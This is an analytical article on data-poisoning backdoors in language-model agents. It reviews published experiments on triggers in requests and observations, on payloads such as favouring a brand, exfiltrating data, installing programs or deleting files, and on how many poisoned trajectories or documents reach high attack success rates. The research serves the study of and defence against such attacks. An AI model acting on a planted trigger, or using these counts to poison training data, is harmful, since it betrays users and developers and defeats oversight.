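# How much poisoned data it takes to backdoor a multi-step language model agent

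## What is a backdoored agent, and how is its poisoned data counted?

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a machine-learning model do something an attacker chose in advance when a particular feature appears in its input. Otherwise, the model behaves normally. Attackers usually install backdoors by data poisoning, which means slipping doctored examples into the model's training data. Researchers first described such attacks on image classifiers, then on language models, and more recently on agents, which are language models that click, buy, send messages and run commands as well as write.

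A huge training set gives a developer some protection if an attacker must poison a fixed share of it, because even a tenth of a percent is more than most attackers could plant. But a bigger data set doesn't help if the attacker needs only a fixed number of doctored examples. The best-known evidence for a fixed number comes from models that learned to produce one simple kind of bad text. It may be harder to teach an agent to go wrong over ten or twenty steps.

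### An agent that buys shoes

An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, gets the result and chooses again. Suppose someone asks an agent for waterproof walking shoes in size 42 for under 80 euros. The model writes a short thought about what to do, then an action, such as a search. The shop's website returns a page of results. The model reads that page, writes another thought and opens a product. It continues this way until it buys a pair. An observation is whatever the environment returns after an action, such as a web page or a tool's output. A trajectory is the full record of one task, from the request through each thought, action and observation in order.

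Researchers often have agents do this errand in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The version in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) has 1,000 products and stops the agent after 30 actions.

Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, backdoored a shopping agent. When a customer asked for a certain kind of shoe, the agent searched for a single brand and bought from it. It handled other requests normally. The kind of shoe was the trigger, the input feature that activates the backdoor. Favouring the brand was the payload, the action or actions the attacker wants when the trigger is present. In a second version, the trigger was in an observation. The agent searched as usual and favoured the brand only after it appeared in the shop's search results.

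Payloads differ a lot in length. Leaking a customer's address takes one tool call, after which the agent can return to its task. Steering a whole shopping trip means changing the search, the clicks and the purchase. Most published counts of poisoned data are for short payloads.

Developers commonly train agents by supervised fine-tuning, which is further training of a model to imitate example outputs, here usually trajectories. *AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used collection of trajectories called AgentInstruct. Zeng and colleagues built it largely by having OpenAI's GPT-4 carry out tasks in six settings, including shopping, and kept the 1,866 trajectories that scored well enough. Fine-tuning then makes the recorded thoughts and actions more probable, but not the observations, because they computed the training loss only on the model's own output. An attacker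 who can contribute to such a collection adds trajectories in which the trigger occurs and the recorded actions are the payload, and the model learns to imitate those too.

### Poisoned weights and planted text

Poisoning of this sort changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Other attacks leave the weights alone and plant text in an agent's long-term memory, in the documents it searches or on a page it will visit, relying on the model to act on that text when it reads it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, and Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, both treat these attacks as a different line of work. A count of planted passages measures how easily the agent finds and acts on them, not how many examples a model needs to learn a rule. Deleting the passages also ends the attack, whereas a poisoned model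 keeps its rule wherever it is deployed.

In one borderline case, Boisvert and colleagues planted instructions in web pages and tool outputs that a "teacher" agent encountered while collecting trajectories. The teacher followed the instructions, and a smaller "student" model trained on its trajectories learned to follow them too. Before this training, the planted text already worked on the student in 17 percent of tests on τ-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with tools, and in 41 percent on WebArena, a benchmark of web navigation. After fine-tuning, it worked in 100 percent and about 92 percent. The increase comes from changes that training made to the student's weights, so the experiment counts as data poisoning even though the attacker never altered the data set directly.

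### Three measures, and how far to trust them

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered tests in which the agent carries out the payload, but teams define success differently. Yang and colleagues counted a trajectory as a success if its thoughts and actions showed the intended favouritism. Boisvert and colleagues required the agent to make the malicious call with the address the attacker had chosen. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence, and its ASR is the rate at which malicious behaviour escapes detection. An ASR of 4 percent in that paper can therefore describe a thoroughly backdoored agent whose malicious behaviour is usually detected. Li, Liang and colleagues also poisoned half the training data to give the defence a hard test, so we can't tell from their experiments how little poison would have been enough.

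The reported success rate also depends on how many responses are sampled. Hu and colleagues mostly report Pass@32, the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 sampled responses contains the payload. They use it because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. In one of their settings, the payload appeared in 1.8 percent of individual responses, but the Pass@32 was 10.5 percent. If every response had carried the same independent 1.8 percent chance, 32 tries would have succeeded on about 44 percent of prompts, so the successes must have been concentrated on a minority of them. Comparing a Pass@32 figure with a single-attempt ASR therefore can't show which attack is stronger.

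The false-trigger rate is the share of tests without the trigger in which the payload appears anyway. Yang and colleagues tried their backdoored shoppers on 200 requests that lacked the trigger, and the agents bought the favoured brand in one or two cases (0.5 to 1 percent), all of them requests for other shoes. Hu and colleagues' backdoored agents produced the payload in at most 0.06 percent of responses to prompts without the trigger.

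An agent trained without poison may also happen to do what the attacker wants, such as buying a popular brand. In the test where the trigger was in the search results, two such agents trained by Yang and colleagues had ASRs of 7 and 9 percent. Low ASRs on that test mean little until one subtracts this baseline. Small ASRs are easier to interpret when the payload is something an unpoisoned agent would almost never do, such as sending private data to a stranger's server.

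The last measure is the task success rate, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes. Attackers want it high because a developer would discard an agent that had stopped working. In the teacher-and-student experiment, the student completed about 23 percent of the τ-Bench tasks before fine-tuning and 44 percent after fine-tuning on the contaminated set, so a developer who looked only at this rate would have thought the data was good.

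### Trajectories, step samples and documents

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in the training data, and the poison rate is their share of all training examples. With *p* poisoned and *c* clean examples, the rate is *p* / (*p* + *c*). Both measures depend on what counts as one example, which studies of agents have defined in at least three ways.

Some studies count trajectories. Yang and colleagues added up to 50 poisoned trajectories to the 1,866 in AgentInstruct. Other studies split trajectories into step samples, each pairing one observation with the action that followed it. The web-navigation data of Boisvert and colleagues consist of about 45,000 such pairs. Studies of pretraining count documents. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of web text.

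*ShoppingBench* (2025) divides 2,410 shopping trajectories into 5,552 separate training samples. The number of samples per trajectory depends on the trajectory's length, which varies even among shopping tasks. GPT-4's WebShop trajectories in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) average a little over eight steps, more than twice the average for the WebShop trajectories in AgentInstruct.

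| Shopping data | Trajectories | Steps | Steps per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ShoppingBench* | 2,410 | 5,552 | 2.3 |
| Zeng and colleagues, WebShop part | 351 | about 1,290 | 3.7 |
| *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, larger set | 11,338 | about 93,700 | 8.3 |
| *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, smaller model | 497 | 4,780 | 9.6 |
| *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, larger model | 567 | 6,264 | 11.0 |

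If a dataset contains 50 poisoned trajectories of 8 steps each, they can be split into 400 step samples. If the payload is a single action, 50 of those samples contain it and the other 350 show an agent shopping normally. If the payload runs from the third step to the end, 300 samples contain it. Researchers could then report 50, 300 or 400 poisoned examples, depending on whether they count trajectories, samples with the payload, or all samples from poisoned trajectories. The poison rate also depends on the unit counted. If the full dataset has 2,000 trajectories, all 8 steps long, the rate is 2.5 percent by trajectory. By step, a single-action payload appears in 50 of 16,000 samples, or about 0.3 percent.

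Converting step samples to trajectories can be just as misleading. Each poisoned web sample of Boisvert and colleagues pairs an observation containing the trigger with the malicious action, without any earlier or later steps. So 225 of their samples contain 225 demonstrations of the payload. An attacker who had to supply whole trajectories with one malicious action each would need 225 trajectories, or 1,800 step samples at eight steps per trajectory, to show the model the payload equally often.

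The poisoning rate also depends on the size of the dataset. Fifty poisoned examples are 2.5 percent of a set of 2,000 but 0.11 percent of a set of 45,000. For 450 examples, the rates are 22.5 percent and 1 percent. Boisvert and colleagues give both the rate and the count. In their tool-use data, which had about 4,000 clean samples, a 2.5 percent rate meant 100 poisoned samples. In their web data, a 1 percent rate meant 454, more than four times as many.

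The poisoning rate depends on which clean data are included in the total, even when the number of poisoned examples stays the same. The 50 poisoned trajectories used by Yang and colleagues made up 12.5 percent of the shopping data and 2.6 percent of the whole agent data set. In a further run, the team added about 3,800 general conversations, which reduced the share to 0.9 percent. The count reflects an attacker's effort better than the rate does, because the attacker has to make and place each example and usually can't control how much clean data surrounds it.

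The number of poisoned examples can also differ from the number of exposures, because a model may be trained on each example more than once. Yang and colleagues made three training passes over their agent data, so the model was trained on each poisoned trajectory three times, whereas some other studies make a single pass.

Document counts are hard to compare because documents vary in length. Hu and colleagues give 2,500 poisoned documents as 0.0005 percent of a corpus of 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read), or about 200 tokens per document. In the best-known pretraining study, the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, about eight times as long. Counting tokens instead solves this problem, but it doesn't make documents comparable with trajectories. In pretraining, a model learns to predict all the text in a document, including the trigger. In fine-tuning of the kind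 described above, the long web pages inside a trajectory add thousands of tokens that the model reads but isn't trained to predict.

### The claim that a fixed number is enough

That best-known study is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025). Earlier work on pretraining had assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the corpus, for instance 0.1 percent. For a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1 percent is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Souly and colleagues asked whether an attacker needs close to that many.

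They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently, so the larger models' training data contained far more clean text. Each corpus had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. This gave 24 combinations, each trained with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

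The payload was gibberish, and each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger, and then a run of random tokens. To test a finished model, the team had it continue 300 held-out passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) of the two sets of continuations. An increase of more than 50 means the text is visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, so the attack worked despite a twentyfold difference in the poisoning rate.

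"Near-constant" is a fair description, though it fits the results for 250 documents less closely than those for 500. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published charts showing that with 250 documents, the smallest model began producing gibberish later in training than the others. It ended with a perplexity increase of about 240, while the larger models reached 400 or more. With 500 documents, the curves for all four model sizes nearly overlap.

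In the main comparison, the bigger models were also trained on more clean text. Souly and colleagues raise the possibility that the extra clean text does weaken the poison's effect, but that bigger models may offset this because they tend to learn from fewer examples. The runs with half and double the text partly address this. They vary the amount of clean text fourfold while keeping model size fixed, and the result again depended on the number of poisoned documents the model had seen.

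A second set of pretraining experiments used a different payload, a switch from English to German after the trigger. The team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and varied both how often a batch contained poison and how much it contained. Across poison rates from 0.1 to 5 percent, the backdoor's success again tracked the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. Each sample was less effective when many were packed into one batch. The team guesses that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and that packing samples together results in fewer such updates.

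The fine-tuning experiments are the closest to training an agent. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed the request. For each poisoned example, they added one that showed a refusal of a harmful request without the trigger. The rest of the set was harmless instruction data. They kept the number of poisoned examples fixed and increased the size of the set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Adding clean examples to a poisoned training set is called dilution, and this hundredfold dilution barely changed the attack success rate (ASR).

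They saw the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the switch to German, the ASR passed 80 percent somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. As a rate, that is 5 to 9 percent of the smallest set and 0.05 to 0.09 percent of the largest. The team fitted a formula to these runs, with *n* for the size of the set and *p* for the poison count:

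ASR = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*p*)

Solving for *p* shows that *n* has little effect. For any target ASR, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the required *p* by about five. The team warns that other formulas fit nearly as well, so the exact shape deserves little weight, but the raw result supports the argument without it.

Figures such as 250, 50 and 90 poisoned samples depend on the behaviour being taught and the training recipe. In the GPT-3.5-turbo runs, the number of samples needed to pass 80 percent rose from 20 to 90 as the team lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. When the behaviour and recipe stayed the same, the number hardly grew with the amount of clean data. An attacker who doesn't know the recipe therefore can't predict the number from these results.

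### Why agents remain an open case

Producing gibberish is easy for a model because any random string will do. Switching to German and answering a harmful question are harder, but the models could already write German, and chat models contain plenty of information that they were trained to withhold. In each case the poison links a trigger to something the model can already do, and the model only has to change its behavior once and then keep writing.

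An agent's payload has to be a particular action in a form the environment accepts. Boisvert and colleagues point out that a malformed action produces an error. The agent may also see the trigger several pages before it has to act on it. If the payload runs over many steps, the agent has to keep pursuing the attacker's aim while reading pages the attacker never saw. Learning to do this might take more examples, but it might not, since a model that already shops competently might need to learn only which brand to shop for.

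Souly and colleagues make no claims about agentic backdoors, which they list as future work, and ask whether more complex behaviours require more poisoned data. Anthropic's summary limits the result to simple, low-stakes backdoors and notes that earlier researchers found it harder to backdoor code or get around safety guardrails. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 analysis of hidden compromise in agents, concludes that the 250-document result makes a data-theft backdoor more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could install one in a frontier model.

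Souly and colleagues chose gibberish for the pretraining experiments partly because they could measure it on a raw pretrained model. But a pretrained model goes through several more rounds of training before anyone deploys it as an agent, so the backdoor would also need persistence, meaning it would have to survive later training on data without the poison. This is less of a problem for the fine-tuning result, because there the attacker poisons a late stage of training and starts from a model that can already follow instructions. If the near-constant count carries over to agents at all, it is more likely to do so in fine-tuning.

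Hu and colleagues have since tested the 250-document figure on agents. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with 250 poisoned documents in the corpus, turned them into agents that write shell commands, and got a Pass@32 of zero at every size. These were single runs with short documents, so they don't refute the figure. At about 200 tokens each, the 250 documents came to some 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish experiments. That is less than a third of the tokens in 100 of the gibberish documents, which had already proved too few to produce gibberish.

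## How does one trigger change a whole sequence of actions?

A language model writes a trajectory one step at a time, and at each step it reads everything that has happened so far. A change at the second step can therefore affect the tenth, even if the attacker never planned the tenth. This affects how much poison an attack needs, because the model can already do some of the steps in a payload, while others are new to it.

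### The probability of a poisoned trajectory

Yang and colleagues describe an agent that receives a user's request, *q*. At step *i*, the model writes a thought and takes an action, which they treat as one unit, *ta*ᵢ, because the action usually follows directly from the thought. The environment, *O*, responds to the action with an observation, *o*ᵢ. The model's weights are θ, and π is the probability the model gives to a particular thought and action. A trajectory has *N* steps, and the last one contains the agent's final answer.

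When the agent runs, it samples each *ta*ᵢ according to π, given the request and all the earlier thoughts, actions and observations. The probability that it produces a particular three-step trajectory is therefore a product:

π(*ta*₁ | *q*) × π(*ta*₂ | *q*, *ta*₁, *o*₁) × π(*ta*₃ | *q*, *ta*₁, *o*₁, *ta*₂, *o*₂)

The vertical bar means "given". On a three-step shopping trip, the first factor is the probability of a certain search given the customer's request. The second is the probability of opening a certain product given the request, the search and the page of results, and the third is the probability of buying it given all of that. A longer trajectory has one more factor for each additional step.

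To install a backdoor, the attacker collects poisoned trajectories and adjusts θ to make this product as large as possible, on average, across them. The observations appear only to the right of the bar. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't edit them, because the environment supplies them. Observations after the deviation differ from those on a normal run only because the agent acted differently. For example, a search for one brand returns that brand's products. In *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoored coding agents, the attacker does edit observations, inserting the trigger into recorded tool outputs before training.

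### Three forms of attack

Yang and colleagues distinguish three forms of attack. In one, the Query-Attack, the trigger is in the user's request. The agent may deviate immediately, for example by adding a brand to its first search, or it may begin normally and deviate later. In one example, a user asks an agent to delete a single file from a folder. The agent looks through the folder, then deletes everything in it.

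In an Observation-Attack, the trigger appears in something the environment returns, so the agent must take at least one normal step before it can deviate. Yang and colleagues found this kind of trigger harder to teach than one in the request.

In a Thought-Attack, the agent takes altered steps but still reaches a correct final answer. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that always uses one particular translation tool. The user gets a good translation, but whoever runs the tool sees the text. The name is slightly misleading, since the agent's actions change as well as its thoughts. Yang and colleagues measured both whether the agent used only the chosen tool and whether it called that tool at least once, since a single call is enough for an eavesdropper.

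This scheme combines two separate questions: where the trigger appears and whether the final answer changes. A trigger in an observation could also alter the agent's steps but leave the final answer correct. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) sorts attacks only by whether the trigger enters through the agent's planning, memory or tools. In each case, the agent's record of the task carries the trigger's effects into later steps.

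### Which words the model learns to produce

Fine-tuning reduces a number called the loss. Each token in a training example adds to the loss the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so less probable tokens add more. Taking logarithms also turns the product above into a sum, with a separate term for each step.

Developers normally leave the request and the observations out of the loss, which is called masking. The usual reason, given in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training models after pretraining, is that without masking the model would learn to predict a search engine's output as if that output were its own choice.

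Under this convention, a backdoored agent learns what to do after reading the trigger, but not how to write the trigger itself. The loss also covers the normal steps in a poisoned trajectory, so much of the training may go to those steps. Syros and colleagues concentrate the training on the payload by masking everything up to and including the observation that contains the trigger. They can do this because their attacker runs the fine-tuning and publishes the finished model. An attacker who only contributes trajectories to another developer's data set can't control the mask.

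Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, dropped the standard mask when they fine-tuned command-line agents on 50,000 trajectories. They applied the loss to the terminal's output too, which made up about 45 percent of the tokens. They reasoned that an agent which can predict what a command will do is better prepared to choose the next one. At first, the agents did about as well as conventionally trained ones. After reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, the smaller of their two models solved 7.2 percent of test tasks on the first attempt, against 5.6 percent for its conventional counterpart. The larger model did slightly worse than its counterpart on the first attempt but better when given sixteen attempts.

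*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026), by contrast, applies the imitation loss to actions but not to reasoning, and adds a penalty that keeps the reasoning close to the original model's.

Both recipes would change what a model learns from a poisoned trajectory, though neither paper is about backdoors. If the loss included observations, the model would also learn to predict the trigger. Without an imitation loss on reasoning, a doctored thought would have much less effect than a doctored action. Leaving out that loss could weaken some attacks, since Syros and colleagues found that theirs depended heavily on the reasoning in the poisoned examples.

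### How one deviation carries the rest

In an invented example, a poisoned shopping trajectory has eight steps and differs from normal behaviour only in its first search. Before poisoning, the model gives that search a probability of 0.001 and each of the seven later steps a probability of 0.9, so the trajectory has a probability of about 0.0005. If training raises the probability of the first search to 0.95 and leaves the others unchanged, the trajectory's probability rises to about 0.45. The unusual search also accounts for about 90 percent of the initial loss, so learning that one step provides most of the possible reduction in loss.

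The later steps were already likely because they follow sensibly from the altered history. Once the agent has searched for one brand, the results page is full of that brand's shoes. A competent shopping agent would then choose a pair in the right size and pay for it, with or without a backdoor.

The attack only works if the agent can complete the new sequence of actions. Yang and colleagues noticed that when the favoured brand had no product that met the customer's requirements, their agents could go back and forth between product pages until they ran out of steps.

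Models may also continue a bad course of action simply because it is in their history. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as new words came in. When the researchers replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones, models with more errors in their history were less accurate at turn 100. Larger models were still susceptible, but versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering were not. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made these versions less likely to continue a pattern, or that removing their earlier reasoning from the history helped.

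*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) showed 17 models a record of three harmful actions and asked them to choose the next action from two safe and two unsafe options. With a neutral instruction, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose no unsafe options in 100 scenarios, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose one in 76. When the instruction also told the models to stay consistent with their past strategy, those four models chose an unsafe option in 91 to 98 percent of scenarios. When the history was harmless, no model given the same instruction chose an unsafe option in more than 8 percent of scenarios.

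So a harmful history is enough to make some models continue, but not others. None of these models had a backdoor, and Rodríguez Salgado turned off extended reasoning where possible, but I still expect the difference to matter for poisoning. Buying the wrong brand looks innocent at every step after the first, so nothing would prompt a well-behaved model to stop. If every step looks harmful, the poisoned data may have to train the model to continue as well as to start.

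### Four kinds of payload

The visible length of a payload is therefore a poor guide to how much the model has to learn. There is a partial precedent for classifying payloads in reinforcement learning, where *TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) separates action-level backdoors, which make an agent take one specific action, from policy-level backdoors, which change its long-term objective without specifying the individual actions. For language model agents, it helps to distinguish four kinds of payload.

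A trigger can make the agent take one extra action and then carry on with its task. Syros and colleagues call this an interleaving payload. In one of their examples, a command installs a hidden program while the agent continues with its coding work. The model can already do the rest of the task, so it only has to learn the extra action and when to take it. Hu and colleagues also use a single command as their payload.

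Syros and colleagues call an action that ends the task a truncating payload. For example, a coding agent that deletes its working files has nothing left to work on. The model must learn both to take the destructive action and to stop afterwards, so the poisoned examples end with a closing turn. But the attack's success still depends on one decision, because the damage is done before the model stops.

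**The trigger can change the agent's goal.** The agent then uses skills it already has to pursue the attacker's aim, such as shopping for one brand. The model may need to learn only a preference, even though this can change every page the agent visits and every click it makes. It might apply that preference once, when it searches, or several times if other brands keep appearing in the results.

If the attacker wants a specific sequence of actions, the agent's ordinary competence won't produce it. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) build an attack of this kind, in which each malicious step has its own trigger and its own training examples.

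Some payloads fall between these kinds. An agent that always calls one translation tool has a changed preference, but a single call is enough if the attacker only wants to read the text once. It is more useful to count the decisions the attack needs that the model wouldn't make without the poison.

### How errors compound

If a payload depends on one learned decision that the model makes correctly in 95 percent of triggered tasks, the attack succeeds 95 percent of the time, provided the agent handles everything else. If the payload needs ten independent steps to go right, and each has a 95 percent chance, the attack succeeds about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10). To get back to 95 percent overall, the model would have to be about 99.5 percent reliable at every step.

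| Payload | Decisions learned from the poison | Success at 95 percent per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted action | 1 | 95% |
| Action that ends the task | 1 | 95% |
| Changed goal, applied three times | 3 | 86% |
| Fixed sequence of ten steps | 10 | 60% |

Sinha and colleagues use the same calculation for ordinary tasks. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, it completes *t* steps with probability *p*^*t*. Its chance of finishing falls below half by the 14th step at 95 percent per step, and by the 69th at 99 percent.

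Success rates for single steps can make a long payload look more reliable than it is. Qiu and colleagues report that one model got the three steps of their attack right 99, 98 and 95 percent of the time. The average is 97 percent, but if the errors were independent, the model would get all three steps right about 92 percent of the time.

Yang and colleagues' product of probabilities doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each factor is already conditional on the earlier steps. But setting every factor to 0.95 assumes that the chance of success is the same at each step, whatever the task and however the earlier steps went. The calculation also treats any single error as fatal, which can be wrong in several ways.

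Detecting the trigger may be the only difficult part of the attack. Suppose the model detects it in 95 percent of tasks and then always completes all ten steps of the payload. Each step succeeds in 95 percent of tasks, and so does the whole attack, because all the failures occur in the same tasks.

The agent may also recover from a mistake. If it fails to search for the favoured brand, it can still pick that brand from the results, and if a malformed command returns an error message, it can try again. A fixed sequence gives it fewer chances to recover, especially if each step depends on the one before.

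Reliability can also change over a sequence of actions. In the running-total experiment, most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested without extended reasoning fell below 50 percent task accuracy within 15 turns. A success rate measured at the first step of a payload may therefore overstate success at later steps. It could instead understate it if each malicious action in the history makes the next one more likely.

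Finally, tasks differ in difficulty. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Ord later concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on, and shows why success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish this. If half of all tasks carry a 1 percent risk of failure at each step and the other half carry a 10 percent risk, the average risk among runs still going falls from 5.5 percent at the first step to 3.7 percent at the tenth. The average falls even though each task's risk stays constant, because most of the runs that fail early are on the hard tasks.

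Zhao's remedy is to run the same task more than once. Suppose a backdoor succeeds in 60 percent of triggered runs. If every task has the same 60 percent chance, two runs will both succeed 36 percent of the time. If the backdoor always works on some tasks and never on others, both runs will succeed 60 percent of the time. The first result suggests unreliable execution and the second a backdoor that fails to generalise to certain tasks, but the average success rate is the same in both cases.

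A ten-step payload requires more reliability at each step than a single malicious action, but it doesn't necessarily require more poisoned trajectories, because each trajectory that contains the whole payload demonstrates all ten steps. Fifty such trajectories give the model fifty examples of each step, just as fifty single-action trajectories would give it fifty examples of that action. The longer payload needs more trajectories only if fifty examples per step are too few to reach the higher reliability, or if some of its steps are harder to learn.

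## How many poisoned trajectories did fine-tuning attacks need?

Fifty poisoned trajectories is a realistic number for a fine-tuning attack. Yang and colleagues used at most 50 to backdoor their shopping agent, and one version of the attack worked in every test with 40. Two other teams have also varied the amount of poison in an agent's fine-tuning data. In the experiments where the three teams reached an attack success rate above 90 percent, the smallest number of poisoned examples needed ranged from about 20 to 454, depending on the task, the training method and what the team counted as one example.

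### Shopping for one brand

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, on AgentInstruct plus between 5 and 50 poisoned trajectories. They generated the poisoned trajectories with GPT-4, checked them by hand, and kept only those in which the purchase still matched the customer's request fairly well. These counts include only trajectories that passed this check, so an attacker who wanted poison of the same quality would probably have to generate more.

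Each ASR below comes from 100 shopping requests.

| Poisoned trajectories | Share of shopping data | Share of all training data | ASR, trigger in request | ASR, trigger in observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7–9% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 0.3% | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 0.5% | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 5.4% | 1.1% | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 7.9% | 1.6% | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 10.2% | 2.1% | 100% | 78% |
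| 50 | 12.5% | 2.6% | 100% | 78% |

Five poisoned trajectories were enough for the attack to work in 37 percent of tests when the trigger was in the request. A control agent trained with 50 additional normal trajectories for the same requests never showed the behaviour, so extra training on buying shoes doesn't explain the result.

When the trigger was in an observation, the attack needed more poisoned trajectories and never became fully reliable. Five trajectories gave an ASR only 8 to 10 points above that of the unpoisoned agents. That baseline is a little odd, because the team had tried to choose test requests on which an unpoisoned agent would pick another brand. The ASR hardly changed between 10 and 30 trajectories, then rose to 78 percent at 40. With 100 tests, a measured ASR of 50 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 40 to 60 percent, so there may have been a modest rise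 between 10 and 30 trajectories that the tests didn't detect.

The two versions probably differ because a search for the brand fills the results page with its products, while in the observation version the agent has to pick the brand out of a page of competing products.

The backdoored agents still bought shoes, but their purchases matched the requests less closely. With 50 poisoned trajectories, they completed 94 percent of the triggered tasks in the request version and 89 percent in the observation version, slightly more than the unpoisoned agents. Their average score for matching the request was 48 out of 100 in the request version, compared with 62 to 65 for unpoisoned agents, and 40 in the observation version, compared with 55 to 64.

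A broader trigger made the same 50 trajectories less effective. When Yang and colleagues extended the trigger from one kind of shoe to a range of clothing and footwear, the ASR was 68 percent with the trigger in the request and 61 percent with it in an observation. They suggest that some of the clean trajectories weakened the backdoor, because they contained requests for similar goods and showed the agent buying other brands. The team didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, an attacker needs more poisoned trajectories when the trigger is common in the clean data.

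To attack the agent's choice of translation tool, the team used about 4,000 trajectories from ToolBench, a large collection of tool-use tasks. Of these, 80 involved translation. The team varied how many of those 80 called the attacker's tool, testing 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80, and split the rest equally between two rival tools. The poisoned agents became more likely to call the attacker's tool when asked to translate, and completed about as many other tasks as an unpoisoned agent.

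Eighty trajectories are only 2 percent of that training set, but the translation attack requires more access than this percentage suggests. In the shopping experiments, the attacker adds poisoned examples to a dataset without changing the rest. In the strongest version of the translation attack, every translation example calls the attacker's tool, so the attacker has to control all the translation data. In the weakest version, the attacker's tool appears in 20 examples and each rival tool in 30, so an agent that copied these proportions would choose the attacker's tool a quarter of the time.

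### The same poison with two training methods

*BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) attacked agents on three tasks from AgentInstruct. The operating-system agent downloaded and ran the attacker's program when the request contained the trigger. The web-navigation agent clicked a button the attacker had hidden in a page, and the shopping agent bought a product the attacker had listed, regardless of what the customer wanted. Each payload takes only one or two actions.

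The team fine-tuned with AdaLoRA and QLoRA, two forms of LoRA, which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. AdaLoRA adjusts how many added weights each part of the model gets during training. QLoRA saves memory by storing the original weights at lower precision.

Wang and colleagues report the poisoned data as a share of the training data and say only that the count never exceeded 500. The counts below are closer estimates, calculated by multiplying those shares by the number of training trajectories. Zeng and colleagues list 195 trajectories for operating-system tasks, 122 for web navigation and 351 for shopping, and Wang and colleagues trained on 80 percent of each, or 156, 98 and 281. The ASRs are for ChatGLM3-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

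| Task | Reported share | Estimated poison count | ASR with AdaLoRA | ASR with QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 20% | 31 | 35% | 100% |
| Operating system | 60% | 94 | 70% | 100% |
| Operating system | 100% | 156 | 85% | 100% |
| Web navigation | 20% | 20 | 91% | 100% |
| Web navigation | 60% | 59 | 100% | 100% |
| Web navigation | 100% | 98 | 100% | 100% |
| Shopping | 20% | 56 | 86% | 100% |
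| Shopping | 60% | 168 | 94% | 97% |
| Shopping | 100% | 281 | 100% | 100% |

On the operating-system task, about 31 poisoned trajectories gave an attack success rate of 35 percent with AdaLoRA and 100 percent with QLoRA. The team set aside a tenth of the data for testing, about 20 trajectories for this task, so these rates probably represent 7 and 20 successes out of 20. With so few tests, the true AdaLoRA rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 59 percent, but it is very unlikely to be close to 100. The gap between these trained models is therefore real, although training settings other than the method may have contributed to it.

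Wang and colleagues did not reach an ASR of 90 percent with AdaLoRA even when they used 156 poisoned trajectories, but 31 were more than enough with QLoRA. Since 31 was the lowest count they tried, the experiment doesn't show how few would have worked.

The web-navigation attack reached an ASR of 91 or 100 percent with about 20 poisoned examples. AgentInstruct breaks this task into single decisions, so each of these examples covers only one step. The agent also only has to pick its action from a list that includes the attacker's button, whereas an agent that leaks data has to write out a complete command.

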